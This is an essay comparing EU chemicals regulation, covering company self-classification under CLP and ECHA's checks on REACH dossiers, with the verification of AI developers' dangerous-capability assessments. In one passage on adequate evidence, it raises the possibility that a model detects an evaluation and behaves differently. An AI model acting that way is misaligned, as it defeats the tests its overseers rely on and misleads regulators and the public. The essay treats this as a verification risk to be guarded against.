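# Company self-classification and regulator checks under EU chemicals law, as a model for verifying AI developers' hazard assessments

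## Who assesses the hazard, and who checks the assessment

In the European Union, the company that makes or imports a chemical is the first to decide how dangerous it is. The company gathers the test data, chooses the hazard classes, and files its evidence with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA checks every file for missing parts but examines the quality of only a selection.

Developers of the most capable AI models are in a similar position. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and decide for themselves whether the results are worrying. Regulators in the EU and some US states have begun to ask for the evidence behind these judgements but have little practice in checking it. ECHA has checked company files since 2008, so its record may show what such checks can and cannot do.

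The chemicals side of the comparison draws on two EU laws that are easily confused. Self-classification, in which a supplier decides which legal hazard classes its substance falls into, comes under the regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). The agency checks the company's file under REACH, the 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals.

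### Hazard and risk

Hazard is the harm a thing can do, and risk is how likely it is to do that harm in use. Benzene can cause leukaemia. That hazard is the same whether the benzene is sealed in a refinery pipe or evaporating from an open tray in a workshop, but the risk to a person standing nearby is much greater beside the open tray. Assessing the hazard requires tests on the substance, while assessing the risk also requires an estimate of exposure, meaning who breathes or touches the substance, how much of it, and for how long.

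Exposure is often harder to determine than hazard, and people have long disagreed about how much regulators should depend on it. ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), a paper from a group that campaigns for stricter chemicals law, argues that regulators should act on the hazard of the worst substances and presume that people will be exposed to anything in wide use. Opponents want a detailed exposure estimate for each use first, because a hazardous substance may be manageable in a closed process. ChemSec's main example is bisphenol A, an ingredient of plastics. The EU's food safety authority set a tolerable daily intake for it in 2006, cut the figure by a factor of 10 in 2015, and cut it again by a factor of 20,000 in 2023. Even a reader who rejects ChemSec's conclusion can accept that a finding of "low risk" depends on estimates that can change greatly.

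Classification under CLP is a judgement about hazard alone.

### What the maker knows and what it stands to lose

The maker of a product usually knows it best. A chemical company knows the composition and the impurities, holds whatever tests exist, and can ask its customers what they do with the stuff. Outsiders struggle to catch up. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that laid out the plan for REACH, records that national authorities in charge of assessing a chemical were often unable to establish all its relevant uses. (The maker's knowledge has gaps too. Firms further down the supply chain mix and reuse chemicals in ways the original producer may never hear about.)

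The same maker has reasons to understate the hazard. The Commission put the cost of the basic set of tests at about €85,000 per substance, and the cost of the two higher levels of testing, which look for long-term effects, at roughly €250,000 and €325,000. A bad result can cost far more, since it may lead to warning labels, restrictions or a ban. The Commission had seen that companies usually supplied data when the data looked likely to help them avoid a restriction, and that delay "rewarded" them with a longer time on the market.

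Even without fraud, a company's file will make its product look safer than it is if the company puts off an expensive study or stops looking for hazards once the early results are favourable.

The Commission thought the threat of lawsuits did not correct for this. An injured person generally has to prove that the chemical caused the injury, which is often close to impossible when the illness appears years later and nobody has adequate test data. A company that hasn't done the study that would reveal a hazard is therefore also less likely to be held liable for it.

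### When the authorities did the assessing

If a company has a motive to understate a chemical's hazards, a public authority could assess them instead. The EU tried this, and the results explain much about its present system.

EU chemicals law dates from 1967, and in 1981 it began requiring companies to notify authorities of new chemicals before selling them, according to *European Experience in Chemicals Management* (2011). The 100,106 chemicals already on the market in September 1981 were classed as "existing" substances. Later ones were classed as "new", and companies had to test them before selling more than 10 kilograms. Companies had no comparable duty for existing substances, which made up over 99 percent of the volume on the market. Instead, a 1993 regulation had the Commission draw up priority lists of existing substances and assign each listed substance to a member state, whose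 officials carried out a full risk assessment.

The lists contained 141 substances. Concawe (2006), an industry association, counted about 2,700 chemicals that companies made or imported in volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year, so the lists covered only a small part of the high-volume trade. Of the 141, about 70 had final reports available at the end of 2006, according to the question-and-answer text in EUbusiness' *REACH EU chemicals policy* (2006). ETUI-REHS, the European trade unions' research institute, counted 84 finished assessments by June 2008, about 3 percent of the high-volume chemicals and less than a tenth of one percent of the existing substances. At the pace of the years up to 2006, five or six a year, the authorities would have needed more than five thousand years to assess the 30,000 or so existing substances sold in volumes above one tonne.

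Besides lacking staff, authorities could demand further tests from a company only after showing that a substance might present a serious risk. The European Commission observed that they could hardly ever show this without test results. Each assessment also had to cover every dangerous effect, exposed population and part of the environment. When REACH took effect in June 2007, companies were still carrying out requested tests on 13 of the 141 substances, according to the European Chemicals Agency's *Evaluation under REACH* (2010).

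The rules for new substances had a better record. Companies tested the substances before selling them, and the authorities checked every notification. The Commission judged the resulting knowledge "substantial and reliable", and about 70 percent of the new substances turned out to be dangerous in some respect. That figure cannot be applied directly to the older chemicals, but it gives little reason to presume them harmless. The drawback was the workload. By 2001 the authorities had handled some 2,700 new substances, at considerable expense, while most of the market went unexamined.

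The EU already had a working arrangement in which companies tested chemicals and officials checked everything, but it had no way to apply this to ten times as many chemicals. The Commission's answer was to extend the duty to test and replace the universal check with spot-checks and computerised screening. Officials would check only a sample because there were too many chemicals to check them all, and nobody argued that sampling was a better way to find errors. The same compromise may not be necessary for AI, where there are far fewer files to read.

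### No data, no market

REACH moved the burden of proof from authorities to companies. Authorities previously had to prove a use unsafe before they could restrict it, but companies now have to show that they can adequately control the risks. The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) said this change would let officials turn to evaluating the quality of industry's information "rather than doing risk assessments themselves".

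Article 5 of the regulation, headed *No data, no market*, forbids anyone to manufacture a substance in the EU or place it on the market without registering it, where registration is required. Registration is generally required from one tonne a year per manufacturer or importer. Existing substances had staggered deadlines, the last of them in 2018.

A company that registers a substance, called the registrant, submits a dossier setting out the substance's identity, properties and uses, how it should be classified and how to handle it safely. Each property the dossier must cover, such as toxicity to reproduction, is called an endpoint. The number of endpoints increases when the tonnage reaches 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and from 10 tonnes the registrant must add a chemical safety report. Instead of running a new test for every endpoint, the registrant may rely on older data, predict the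 property from tests on a similar substance (called read-across), or argue that a test is unnecessary, as long as it gives a scientific justification.

The dossier also links the two laws. It contains both the registrant's classification and the studies, so agency staff can compare them.

ECHA receives the dossiers, issues the registration numbers and carries out compliance checks, in which its staff examine whether the information in a dossier meets the legal requirements. National authorities comment on ECHA's draft decisions, investigate suspect substances and enforce the rules. ECHA has no direct enforcement responsibilities, according to *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements*, a review of testing rules. If ECHA finds a fault, any penalty must therefore come from a national authority, often in another country.

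Registration guarantees less than the slogan "no data, no market" suggests. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) issues a registration number once it has found that the dossier is complete and the company has paid the fee. ECHA states explicitly that this completeness check involves no judgement of the quality or adequacy of the data, so a company can market a substance before ECHA has made that judgement. ECHA judges the data later, and only for a fraction of the dossiers, because the work is so extensive.

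### Dangerous-capability assessments

The AI counterpart of the hazard assessment is the dangerous-capability assessment, in which a developer tests and judges whether its model could seriously help someone cause grave harm, or cause it on its own. Developers mostly look at whether the model can help with biological and chemical weapons, break into computer systems, and pursue long tasks, including AI research, without human control. Some tests are sets of questions. In others, the model attacks a mock computer network, or novices attempt a laboratory task with the model's help while a second group attempts it without the model.

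The developer then compares the results with a threshold, a level of capability that it has written down in advance and tied to some action. A typical threshold for biology is that the model could substantially help a person with basic scientific training to make a known weapon. If a model crosses this threshold, the developer usually still releases it, but adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and protects the model's weights more closely. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it without the filters. At the highest thresholds, a developer may commit to delaying release or stopping training until adequate protections exist.

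An AI model's capability corresponds fairly well to a chemical's hazard. A filter lowers the risk without changing the model's capability, just as a sealed pipe lowers the risk from benzene without changing its hazard. AI developers and chemical companies also have similar incentives. A developer knows its model better than any outsider does, and when the model crosses a threshold, the developer loses money and, in a race with rivals, time.

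While EU law sets the criteria for each chemical hazard class, AI developers have so far mostly written their own thresholds. They also decide how to weigh the test results, because usually no single score determines whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Four questions for every case

Anyone who checks a self-assessment, of a solvent or of a model, can put four questions to it:

1. Is the file complete?
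2. Is the evidence adequate?
3. Is it true?
4. Does anything happen if it is not?

Completeness takes the least work to check, and ECHA checks it for every dossier because it has to process large numbers quickly. But a complete dossier can still be weak. In its early compliance checks, the agency found that 5 of 16 dossiers left out studies of reproductive or repeated-dose toxicity without adequate justification, though all of these dossiers had passed the completeness check. The registrants had predicted no toxic effects without giving the scientific grounds the law requires. An AI developer could similarly fill in the section on biological weapons with a test too easy to reveal anything.

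Adequate evidence can still be false, or be about the wrong substance. One of the most common faults ECHA found was that registrants had not clearly described the registered substance and the substance they had tested. A careful study of a pure sample may show little about a commercial product full of impurities. A checker who has only the documents cannot always detect these problems, and needs the raw data, a sample or a repeat of the test to do so. With AI, the equivalent worry is that the developer tested an earlier version than the one it released, or that the model detected the test and behaved differently.

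The old chemicals law failed most plainly on consequences, since companies gained from every year of delay. REACH barred substances without a dossier from the market, but it did less about substances with a poor one. If information was missing, ECHA could order the registrant to supply it, though a decision could take more than a year. If the studies were there but the classification did not fit them, ECHA in 2010 wrote to the registrant asking for a revision and told the member states. ECHA had no power to impose stricter safety measures than those the registrant had proposed. A company that keeps selling during this correspondence has much the same reason to delay as it had before 2007.

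## How suppliers classify their own substances

Article 4 of CLP requires manufacturers, importers and downstream users (companies that use chemicals in their work or mix them into products) to classify any hazardous substance they supply, whatever the tonnage. CLP therefore covers far more substances than REACH registration, which is required only from one tonne a year. According to Food Packaging Forum, a research foundation, a 2021 ECHA report showed that companies had classified about 180,000 substances themselves. Only around 23,000 of these reached the registration threshold, so ECHA has no dossier to check for roughly seven in eight self-classified substances.

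### From the data to the label

Under Article 5, the supplier gathers existing information on the substance, such as animal tests and records of effects on people. CLP does not require the supplier to commission new toxicity tests. One company may classify a substance from a single old study while a competitor selling the same substance has a dozen studies.

The supplier then compares the data with the legal criteria, as Article 9 requires. CLP divides hazards into classes, such as acute toxicity or carcinogenicity, and divides most classes into categories. The categories for acute toxicity are numerical ranges, while those for carcinogenicity depend on how convincing the evidence is, which gives the supplier more room to argue. When the supplier cannot apply the criteria directly, it must use expert judgement to weigh all the evidence together.

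If the substance meets the criteria, the supplier must assign it a category and a hazard statement under Article 13. A hazard statement is a standard phrase such as "Harmful if swallowed". The classification largely determines the label. Article 17 lists the label's contents, including the pictograms, the precautions and a signal word, either "Danger" or "Warning". Article 15 requires the supplier to review the classification when new scientific information appears.

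Article 40 requires manufacturers and importers to notify ECHA of their classifications, which it publishes in its Classification and Labelling Inventory. The duty covers hazardous substances in any quantity and all substances that need REACH registration, according to *The Classification and Labelling Inventory*, a guide from the HSA, Ireland's health and safety regulator. The inventory gets about 16,000 views a day, and companies further down the supply chain consult it when they classify their own products.

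### Two labels for solvent S

Suppose two companies sell the same solvent, S, and each has to decide how poisonous it is to swallow. The usual measure is the dose that kills half the test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a lower number means a more poisonous substance. CLP puts a substance in category 3 if that dose is above 50 and up to 300 mg/kg, and in category 4 if it is above 300 and up to 2,000 mg/kg. Supplier A relies on a study that gives 250 mg/kg, and supplier B on one that gives 400 mg/kg.

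| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal dose in its study | 250 mg/kg | 400 mg/kg |
| Category | 3 | 4 |
| Pictogram | Skull and crossbones | Exclamation mark |
| Signal word | Danger | Warning |
| Hazard statement | Toxic if swallowed | Harmful if swallowed |

Both suppliers have applied the rule correctly. Two sound animal tests can differ this much by chance, and here the legal boundary falls between the two results.

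Companies can also honestly classify the same substance differently for reasons other than chance. The Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals' *How to notify* (2024) lists different impurities and different interpretations of the data or the CLP rules as possible reasons. A's process might leave a poisonous by-product in the solvent while B's process removes it, in which case both labels are right. Or both companies might have both studies, with A relying on the lower figure and B dismissing that test as badly run.

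A customer who sees the two labels cannot tell which of these happened. The customer also cannot rule out that B knew of the lower result and left it out, because B's label and public inventory entry would look the same either way.

The difference carries over into products that contain S. Each supplier has to set an acute toxicity estimate for the solvent, which in this example is the lethal dose from its study. A company that mixes S into a cleaning fluid divides each toxic ingredient's percentage by its estimate, adds up the results, and divides 100 by the total. For a fluid with 15 percent S and no other toxic ingredient, A's estimate gives 100 ÷ (15 ÷ 250), or about 1,667 mg/kg, which is category 4. B's gives about 2,667 mg/kg, which is above the category's upper limit of 2,000. The same fluid therefore has to carry the words "Harmful if swallowed" if the company uses A's estimate, but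 needs no warning about swallowing if it uses B's.

At least both suppliers measured S against the same boundary of 300, which neither could change, whereas an AI developer can change its own threshold.

### How often notifications disagree

The best figures come from ECHA's data for late 2021, which the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) used to prepare a revision of CLP. Of 205,900 notified substances, 78.4 percent had a single self-classification and about 44,500 had more than one. Most of these had only a few, but nearly 5,000, or about 2.4 percent of all notified substances, had six or more. More than 80 percent of the differences concerned health hazards, according to an annex by the European Commission (2022).

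The remaining 21.6 percent includes both justified differences and mistakes, and nobody has separated the two, so it is not an error rate. Some suppliers differ for good reasons, since a powder may be hazardous in a way that a solid block is not. Finding an error rate requires comparing classifications with the evidence. National inspectors did this for mixtures in 2018 and found 17 percent wrongly classified.

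The 78.4 percent is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. A substance with only one notifier cannot have conflicting entries. About a third of notifications come from groups of companies, averaging 44 members, that file one classification together, and some of ECHA's submission tools suggest existing classifications to new notifiers. If 44 companies adopt the result of one study, their agreement is not additional evidence for that result.

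The consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler sent companies a questionnaire for a 2017 study for ECHA, and 59 percent of those that used the inventory had seen several classifications for a single substance. This figure sounds much worse than ECHA's count, but the two are compatible, because a company that looks up hundreds of substances will almost certainly come across at least one conflict. (The main text of the Commission's assessment shortens the finding to 59 percent of companies having "multiple notified classifications for a single substance", which is easy to misread.) The most common explanation, at 28 percent, was that companies had failed to agree, followed by impurities.

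DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a page from the German accident insurers, says that most substances have many different classifications. ECHA's count doesn't support this for the inventory as a whole, though it may be true of widely traded chemicals with many notifiers.

Nobody at ECHA approves an entry before it appears. Software groups identical notifications without a manual check, so a typing error can show up as a separate classification, as HSA's *C&L Inventory* warns. Until the recent revision of CLP, ECHA also had no legal basis to correct obvious mistakes or remove the entries of companies that no longer existed.

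When a company classifies a substance for some hazards but not others, it must tell ECHA whether it lacked data on the others, had inconclusive data, or had good data that did not justify a classification. ECHA leaves this explanation out of the public version of the inventory, so users can't tell whether a substance with no cancer classification was tested and cleared or never tested.

The inventory grew from about 170,000 substances to 360,000 between 2021 and 2025, according to CIRS Group, a compliance consultancy that summarised ECHA's five-yearly report of June 2026. The figures on disagreement date from when the inventory was little more than half its present size, and the disagreement rate among the newer entries could be higher or lower.

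### The duty to try to agree

When entries for the same substance conflict, Article 41 of CLP, reproduced in REACHOnline's *Article 41*, requires notifiers and registrants to "make every effort to come to an agreed entry", but it does not require them to reach agreement. For most of the inventory's history they also had trouble finding each other, because ECHA did not publish the notifiers' names.

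In 2015 ECHA tested whether putting companies in touch with each other would help them resolve differences in how they classified the same substances. It invited about 3,985 companies, which had notified 97 substances between them, to discuss the differences on an online platform. Fewer than 5 percent used it. Nearly 1,000 notifications disappeared during the pilot, but the number of different classifications did not fall, and ECHA closed the platform.

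Supplier B has little reason to accept A's classification. It would have to put a skull and crossbones on its drums, and some customers might switch to another solvent, whereas nothing happens if it ignores the invitation. A has little reason to press the matter either, since it has already done what the law requires.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024) revised CLP partly to deal with this. Under the new Article 40, a notifier whose classification is milder than the most severe one in the inventory must give ECHA a reason for each hazard class. So must a notifier that introduces a more severe classification. If A has already notified solvent S, B must explain why it chose category 4, and if B notified first, A must explain why it chose category 3. Each company must also update its notification within six months of deciding to change a classification.

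The revised Article 42 makes notifiers' names public, unless a company can justify keeping its name confidential. When companies notify as a group, ECHA publishes only the name of the company that files for the others. ECHA must also ask notifiers to correct entries it considers incomplete, incorrect or obsolete.

These changes to Articles 40 and 42 have applied since 1 July 2026. The revision also gives suppliers six months to update a label after a new evaluation leads to a more severe classification, and 18 months for most milder changes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) postponed this rule to 1 January 2028 to give lawmakers time to consider a Commission proposal to simplify the labelling requirements. Until then, a company may have to update its inventory entry by a fixed deadline that does not yet apply to the label its customers see.

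It is doubtful that the duty to give reasons will change many classifications. When the Commission consulted on a similar idea, a public authority objected that ECHA would lack both the resources and the information to tell a good justification from a bad one. B can write "purer sample" as its reason, and the two labels for S will stay as they are unless somebody asks for the analysis of that sample. The requirement still forces B to look at A's entry and commit to an explanation that an inspector could later test.

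Choosing the most severe entry as the reference point was a deliberate departure from the option in the Commission's assessment, under which notifiers would have had to justify any difference from the majority. On the evidence, I think the change was sensible.

When most companies give a substance the same classification, they may have copied one another, and the one company with a stricter classification may hold the only study that reveals the hazard. Some industry representatives wanted to let the majority publicly flag minority entries, but not let the minority flag majority entries. Their proposal would have put pressure on the company with the stricter classification.

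The EEB (2021), a federation of environmental groups, proposed going further by making the most severe self-classification binding on every supplier of a substance. That would settle the case of solvent S at once, and B could no longer gain by choosing the milder study. But one supplier's contaminated sample or mistake on the form could then determine the label for all the others.

### Harmonised classification

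For the most serious hazards, the EU can classify a substance itself. This harmonised classification is listed in Annex VI of CLP and binds every supplier of the substance. Under Article 36, it is normally reserved for hazards such as cancer, genetic mutation, harm to reproduction and, since the revision, hormone disruption. Other hazards, including the acute toxicity of solvent S, generally qualify only if someone shows a need for EU-wide action. The exception is the active ingredients of pesticides and biocides, whose classification the EU harmonises routinely.

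Under Article 37, a national authority usually makes the proposal, but a company may do so if Annex VI has no entry for the hazard. The 2024 revision also lets the Commission ask ECHA or the EU's food safety authority to prepare one. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC), a panel of scientific experts, then gives an opinion. The Commission decides, preferably by the end of the calendar year after the opinion appears. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have two months to object, which they can extend by another two.

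Once the entry applies, Article 4 forbids suppliers from classifying the substance themselves for the hazards the entry covers. They still classify it for every other hazard. A harmonised classification in one of the top two categories for cancer, mutation or reproductive harm also triggers a REACH ban on the substance in consumer products.

The EU added or revised harmonised classifications for 202 substances from 2021 to 2025, and 63 of them fell into those top categories. Over about the same period, the inventory grew by about 190,000 substances, more than 900 for each one the authorities classified. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of the added substances may not have serious hazards. Even so, at about 40 substances a year, the authorities can use the override to correct only a few self-classifications, and it works best if they choose the right ones.

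An entry can also become outdated. Respondents to the Commission's consultation said that companies' own environmental classification of some cobalt compounds may be correct and stricter than the harmonised one, which national authorities had lacked the resources to update. A supplier with new evidence must take a proposal to a national authority and keep to the harmonised classification in the meantime.

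### Titanium dioxide

Regulators can also get the science wrong, or at least fail to show that their conclusions are right. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paints, medicines and toys. In 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed classifying it as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation (category 1B). RAC concluded in 2017 that the evidence supported only the weaker category 2, for suspected carcinogens. The Commission adopted that classification in 2019, for powders containing at least 1 percent of particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

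Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed appeals by France and the Commission on 1 August 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains the reasoning.

The dispute was about how RAC had assessed one scientific study, particularly the density it had assumed for the particles. Titanium dioxide particles clump together, and the gaps in a clump make it less dense than a single particle. A given weight of dust therefore takes up more room in the lungs than it would at the density of a single particle. The volume matters because an animal's lungs can become so full of dust that they stop clearing it, and tumours that appear under those conditions may reveal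 little about the danger of smaller amounts.

The General Court found that the Commission had made a manifest error about the reliability of the study by relying on RAC's opinion. The Court of Justice held that the General Court went too far in deciding for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, which required a scientific assessment. But judges could review whether RAC had considered all the relevant factors, and RAC had not.

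The campaign group foodwatch calls this outcome contradictory in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*. The distinction is consistent, since a judge can see that a committee overlooked clumping without knowing which density is correct. Foodwatch also worries that the ruling will encourage more lawsuits from industry. That is harder to dismiss, because any large assessment leaves something out, and a company with enough at stake can pay experts to find it. The Court's Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the judges, had supported the original classification in February 2025.

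CLP classifies substances by their intrinsic properties, and the General Court had also held that titanium dioxide did not have the intrinsic property of causing cancer. Bergeson and Hutton (2025) report in *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling* that France and the Commission disputed this reading of the law. The Court of Justice did not examine the point, because the flaw in RAC's assessment was enough to decide the case.

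Nine years after the French proposal, no court had ruled that titanium dioxide powder was safe to inhale. The harmonised entry is gone, so each supplier again has to decide whether its titanium dioxide is a suspected carcinogen.

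## How ECHA checks a dossier

ECHA can compare a supplier's classification with the evidence only where it has a REACH dossier, which most self-classified substances lack.

### What the registrants file

According to ECHA's guide for companies, *How to act in dossier evaluation* (2022), REACH's annexes set out the data a dossier must contain, and each higher tonnage band adds one annex to those required for the band below it.

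| Tonnes a year | Annexes | Examples of what the band adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Acute toxicity by mouth, gene mutation in bacteria |
| 10 to 100 | VII and VIII | Screening test for reproductive toxicity |
| 100 to 1,000 | VII to IX | 90-day toxicity study, prenatal developmental toxicity study |
| Over 1,000 | VII to X | Developmental toxicity study in a second species |

Annex VI, which covers the substance's identity and classification, applies at every tonnage.

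Suppose suppliers A and B each make 150 tonnes of solvent S a year. That puts them in the third band, so they need a prenatal developmental toxicity study, in which a laboratory doses pregnant animals and examines the foetuses for deaths and deformities.

Companies file a summary of each study, which must be detailed enough for ECHA to assess the study without the laboratory's full report. This saves ECHA a great deal of reading but makes it dependent on the company's account of what happened in the laboratory. Since June 2008, laboratories have had to run toxicity tests under good laboratory practice, a set of rules on quality control and record-keeping. ECHA can ask for an audit of a study, but it does so for very few of the studies whose summaries it receives. It asked for 12 audits in 2025, 11 of them on studies chosen at random, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

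### One submission for many companies

Companies that register the same substance must submit their data jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, files the shared part of the dossier, and each member adds its own details, including the composition of its product. All the members are responsible for any deficiencies in the shared data, and they must make sure that the substance is appropriately classified.

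Registrants have to share any study on vertebrate animals, so that nobody repeats it. When A and B register solvent S together, B gets access to the study that put the lethal oral dose at 250 mg/kg, so it can no longer say that it knew only of the milder result. B can still argue that its solvent is purer, or that the laboratory ran the test badly.

Under Article 11(3), a company may opt out of the joint data for particular endpoints and file its own. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* reports that ECHA checked 13 dossiers from such companies in 2025 and found nearly all of them deficient. The sample is small and ECHA had singled these companies out, but the result suggests that some companies opt out to avoid paying for good data rather than because they have better data.

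### Substitutes for a test

REACH permits animal tests only as a last resort. A registrant may therefore replace a required test with something else, which the law calls an adaptation. Some adaptations apply to only one endpoint and appear beside it in the annexes. Annex XI contains the general ones, which include older studies, computer predictions, several weaker pieces of evidence taken together, and read-across.

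ECHA and the European Commission's 2019 *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan* says that companies submitted substantially more adaptations, and proposed substantially fewer new tests, than officials had expected 15 years earlier. One reason was that lawmakers had strengthened the provisions on reducing animal testing while negotiating REACH. The adaptations very often lacked a solid scientific justification and took ECHA longer to assess than ordinary test results.

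A and B have no developmental toxicity study on solvent S, so they rely on data from solvent T, which has a slightly longer molecule. In their dossier, they describe the two solvents as structurally similar and cite a screening test in which rats dosed with T had normal litters.

When ECHA assesses a read-across like this one, it checks whether the data on T cover what the required test would have measured, whether the animals received the substance for a comparable time, and whether the result is good enough to classify S. It also needs to know the impurities in both solvents. The read-across for S fails the first check because a screening study does not include the detailed examination of the foetuses' skeletons and internal organs. The dossier also has no evidence that the body breaks down S and T the same way, and a small difference in structure can produce a different breakdown product.

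None of this shows that S harms unborn children. It shows that nobody knows. (An AI developer makes a similar inference when it judges a new model by tests on an earlier one, and it would need to explain why the differences between the two don't matter.)

### Three weeks to check for completeness

Under Article 20, ECHA has three weeks to check a new dossier for completeness. If information is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for the company to supply it. EEB's *Need for speed* (2022) gives this deadline as four months.

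ECHA received 13,978 new dossiers and updates in 2025. Staff looked at 31 percent of them by hand, and software handled the rest. ECHA asked for an update in 639 cases and refused registration in 151.

The dossier for solvent S passes because its section on developmental toxicity contains both a study and a justification. At this stage, Article 20(2) bars ECHA from assessing the quality of either. A and B receive their registration numbers and can sell the solvent.

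EEB calls the three-week limit the "original sin" of REACH and says that a dossier counts as complete once every field contains some text. That is a little unfair, since staff look at nearly a third of the dossiers, but they too have to disregard the quality of the data. EEB wants ECHA to have more time and to judge data quality before a company may sell the substance.

ECHA receives about 14,000 submissions a year, too many to read them all closely, but most are updates or concern substances already on the market. In 2025 companies registered 362 substances for the first time, and 40 substances for the first time above 100 tonnes. ECHA checked 196 substances for compliance that year. It could have checked the 40 substances newly registered above 100 tonnes before sale without doing more checks overall, but it would have had to postpone checks on some older substances.

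### How ECHA chooses dossiers

ECHA may open a compliance check on any dossier at any time, but Article 41(5) sets a minimum share it must check, originally 5 percent of the dossiers in each tonnage band. At the time, the EU thought this share, combined with national penalties, would be enough to make companies comply.

At first the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) chose dossiers partly at random. From 2008 to 2010 it checked 105 and adopted 12 decisions, according to its review of its first ten years of evaluation. Over the next three years it relied increasingly on software that searched dossiers for particular gaps. It carried out 1,464 checks in that period and adopted 329 decisions, and in many of these it asked for only one or two pieces of information.

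Since about 2015, ECHA has concentrated on high-volume substances that are likely to reach people or the environment and might have serious long-term effects, such as cancer or reproductive harm. It has done fewer checks than before but asked for more information in each, averaging five requests per decision in 2017.

Choosing dossiers this way finds more of the important gaps, but it makes the failure rate among checked dossiers a poor guide to the unchecked ones. The German authorities' broader review is a better guide to those.

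By 2019, checking 5 percent of dossiers had clearly not made companies comply. The joint action plan proposed to raise the minimum to 20 percent, and the Commission has since written this into law. The plan also promised that ECHA would screen every dossier submitted by the last registration deadline in 2018. There were about 66,000 of these dossiers, covering about 16,500 substances. ECHA was to finish screening substances above 100 tonnes by 2023 and the rest by 2027.

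In the screening, software first groups substances by chemical structure and other available information. Staff then go through each group and sort the substances into three pools:

- those that authorities already know enough about to start regulating
- those that are a low priority for now
- those that need more data

The third pool supplies most of the candidates for compliance checks. ECHA expected it to contain 35 to 40 percent of the substances above 100 tonnes and about 20 percent of the others. ECHA therefore looks at every substance briefly and reserves the slow examination of the evidence for those where an answer would make a difference. The plan assumed no extra staff for ECHA or the national authorities, so the additional work had to take time from other tasks.

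ECHA met the 20 percent target by the end of 2023, when it had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21 percent of the total, according to a notice on the legal news site JD Supra.

The target is set in dossiers, not substances. If 40 companies register a substance together, one check of their shared data can add 40 registrations to the count. The action plan expected 20 percent of dossiers to correspond to 30 percent of substances. ECHA's later totals of 3,200 and 2,380 checked substances would be only about 19 and 14 percent of the 16,500 substances. The comparison is rough, because the number of registered substances has grown and ECHA has until 2027 to deal with the lower tonnages. Still, a regulator can meet a target for files fastest by choosing the products with the most files.

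### From the compliance check to a decision

ECHA selects solvent S because it is a high-volume substance with a doubtful entry for developmental toxicity. The choice is typical, since prenatal developmental toxicity was among the most common gaps ECHA found in its first ten years.

ECHA staff check that the dossier identifies the substance properly before they look at any toxicity data. They often try to settle identity problems informally. If a company's product falls outside the registration, it is not legally on the market.

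The staff can then examine the whole dossier or only some endpoints. If they find nothing wrong, ECHA closes the check. HSA explains that closure means only that the dossier met the requirements ECHA looked at, and that ECHA may open another check later.

For S, the staff reject the read-across and draft a decision that requires a developmental toxicity study. The draft goes to every registrant whose tonnage makes the study necessary. A company that made 40 tonnes of S a year would not have to provide the study.

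| Step | REACH article | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ECHA examines the dossier and drafts a decision | 41 | 12 months |
| Registrants comment on the draft | 50 | 30 days |
| ECHA considers the comments and may amend the draft | 50 | No limit, but generally 3 to 9 months |
| National authorities propose amendments | 51 | 30 days |
| If they propose any, the Member State Committee seeks agreement | 51 | 15 days to refer the case, then 60 days |
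| Registrants may appeal against the adopted decision | 92 | 3 months |

A and B have 30 days to point out errors in the draft or provide new evidence. They must put any new evidence in their comments, because ECHA does not examine updates to the dossier once it has sent the draft. If it did, a registrant could keep the case open indefinitely by updating the dossier.

They can also avoid the study in two ways at this stage. A supplier that stops making S loses its registration and receives no final decision. A supplier that drops below 100 tonnes can ask ECHA to take the lower tonnage into account, but must document that its volume in the preceding calendar year was in the lower band. Neither option works after ECHA has adopted the decision, so a company that leaves the market after that must still provide the study.

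ECHA then sends the draft decision and the companies' comments to the national authorities. If no authority proposes a change, ECHA adopts the decision. If one does, the draft goes to the Member State Committee, whose members come from the national authorities and must agree unanimously. The companies can comment on the proposed change and send a representative to the open part of the committee's meeting, if there is one, but the members seek agreement in a closed session. If they fail to agree, the Commission decides.

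A single country can therefore take a dispute about one animal test to the Commission. The joint action plan welcomed the right to propose amendments as a quality control but noted that it adds work and time. The plan proposed resolving recurring differences with national authorities in advance, so they would come up less often in individual cases.

The adopted decision sets a deadline for the registrants to update the dossier with the requested data. They have 90 days to tell ECHA which of them will commission the study, and if they don't, ECHA chooses for them. An appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal suspends only the contested requests. If the Board upholds a request, it sets a new deadline.

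A and B could also try to answer the decision with a better read-across, but ECHA will not say whether it is good enough until the deadline has passed. If ECHA then rejects it, they will have missed the deadline without having done the study.

### Testing proposals and substance evaluation

A compliance check is easy to confuse with two other procedures in the same part of REACH. *10 years of REACH evaluation* (Ylä-Mononen, 2018), a presentation by ECHA's then director of evaluation, distinguishes the three.

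The first check covers tests that a company wants to carry out. For the more demanding tests in Annexes IX and X, a registrant has to submit a testing proposal and wait for ECHA's approval. A and B should have done this before commissioning a developmental toxicity study on S to fill the gap. Article 40 requires ECHA to examine every proposal. If the test uses vertebrate animals, ECHA publishes the substance's name and the endpoint, and anyone with relevant data has 45 days to send them in. ECHA then decides whether the test may go ahead and how the laboratory should design it.

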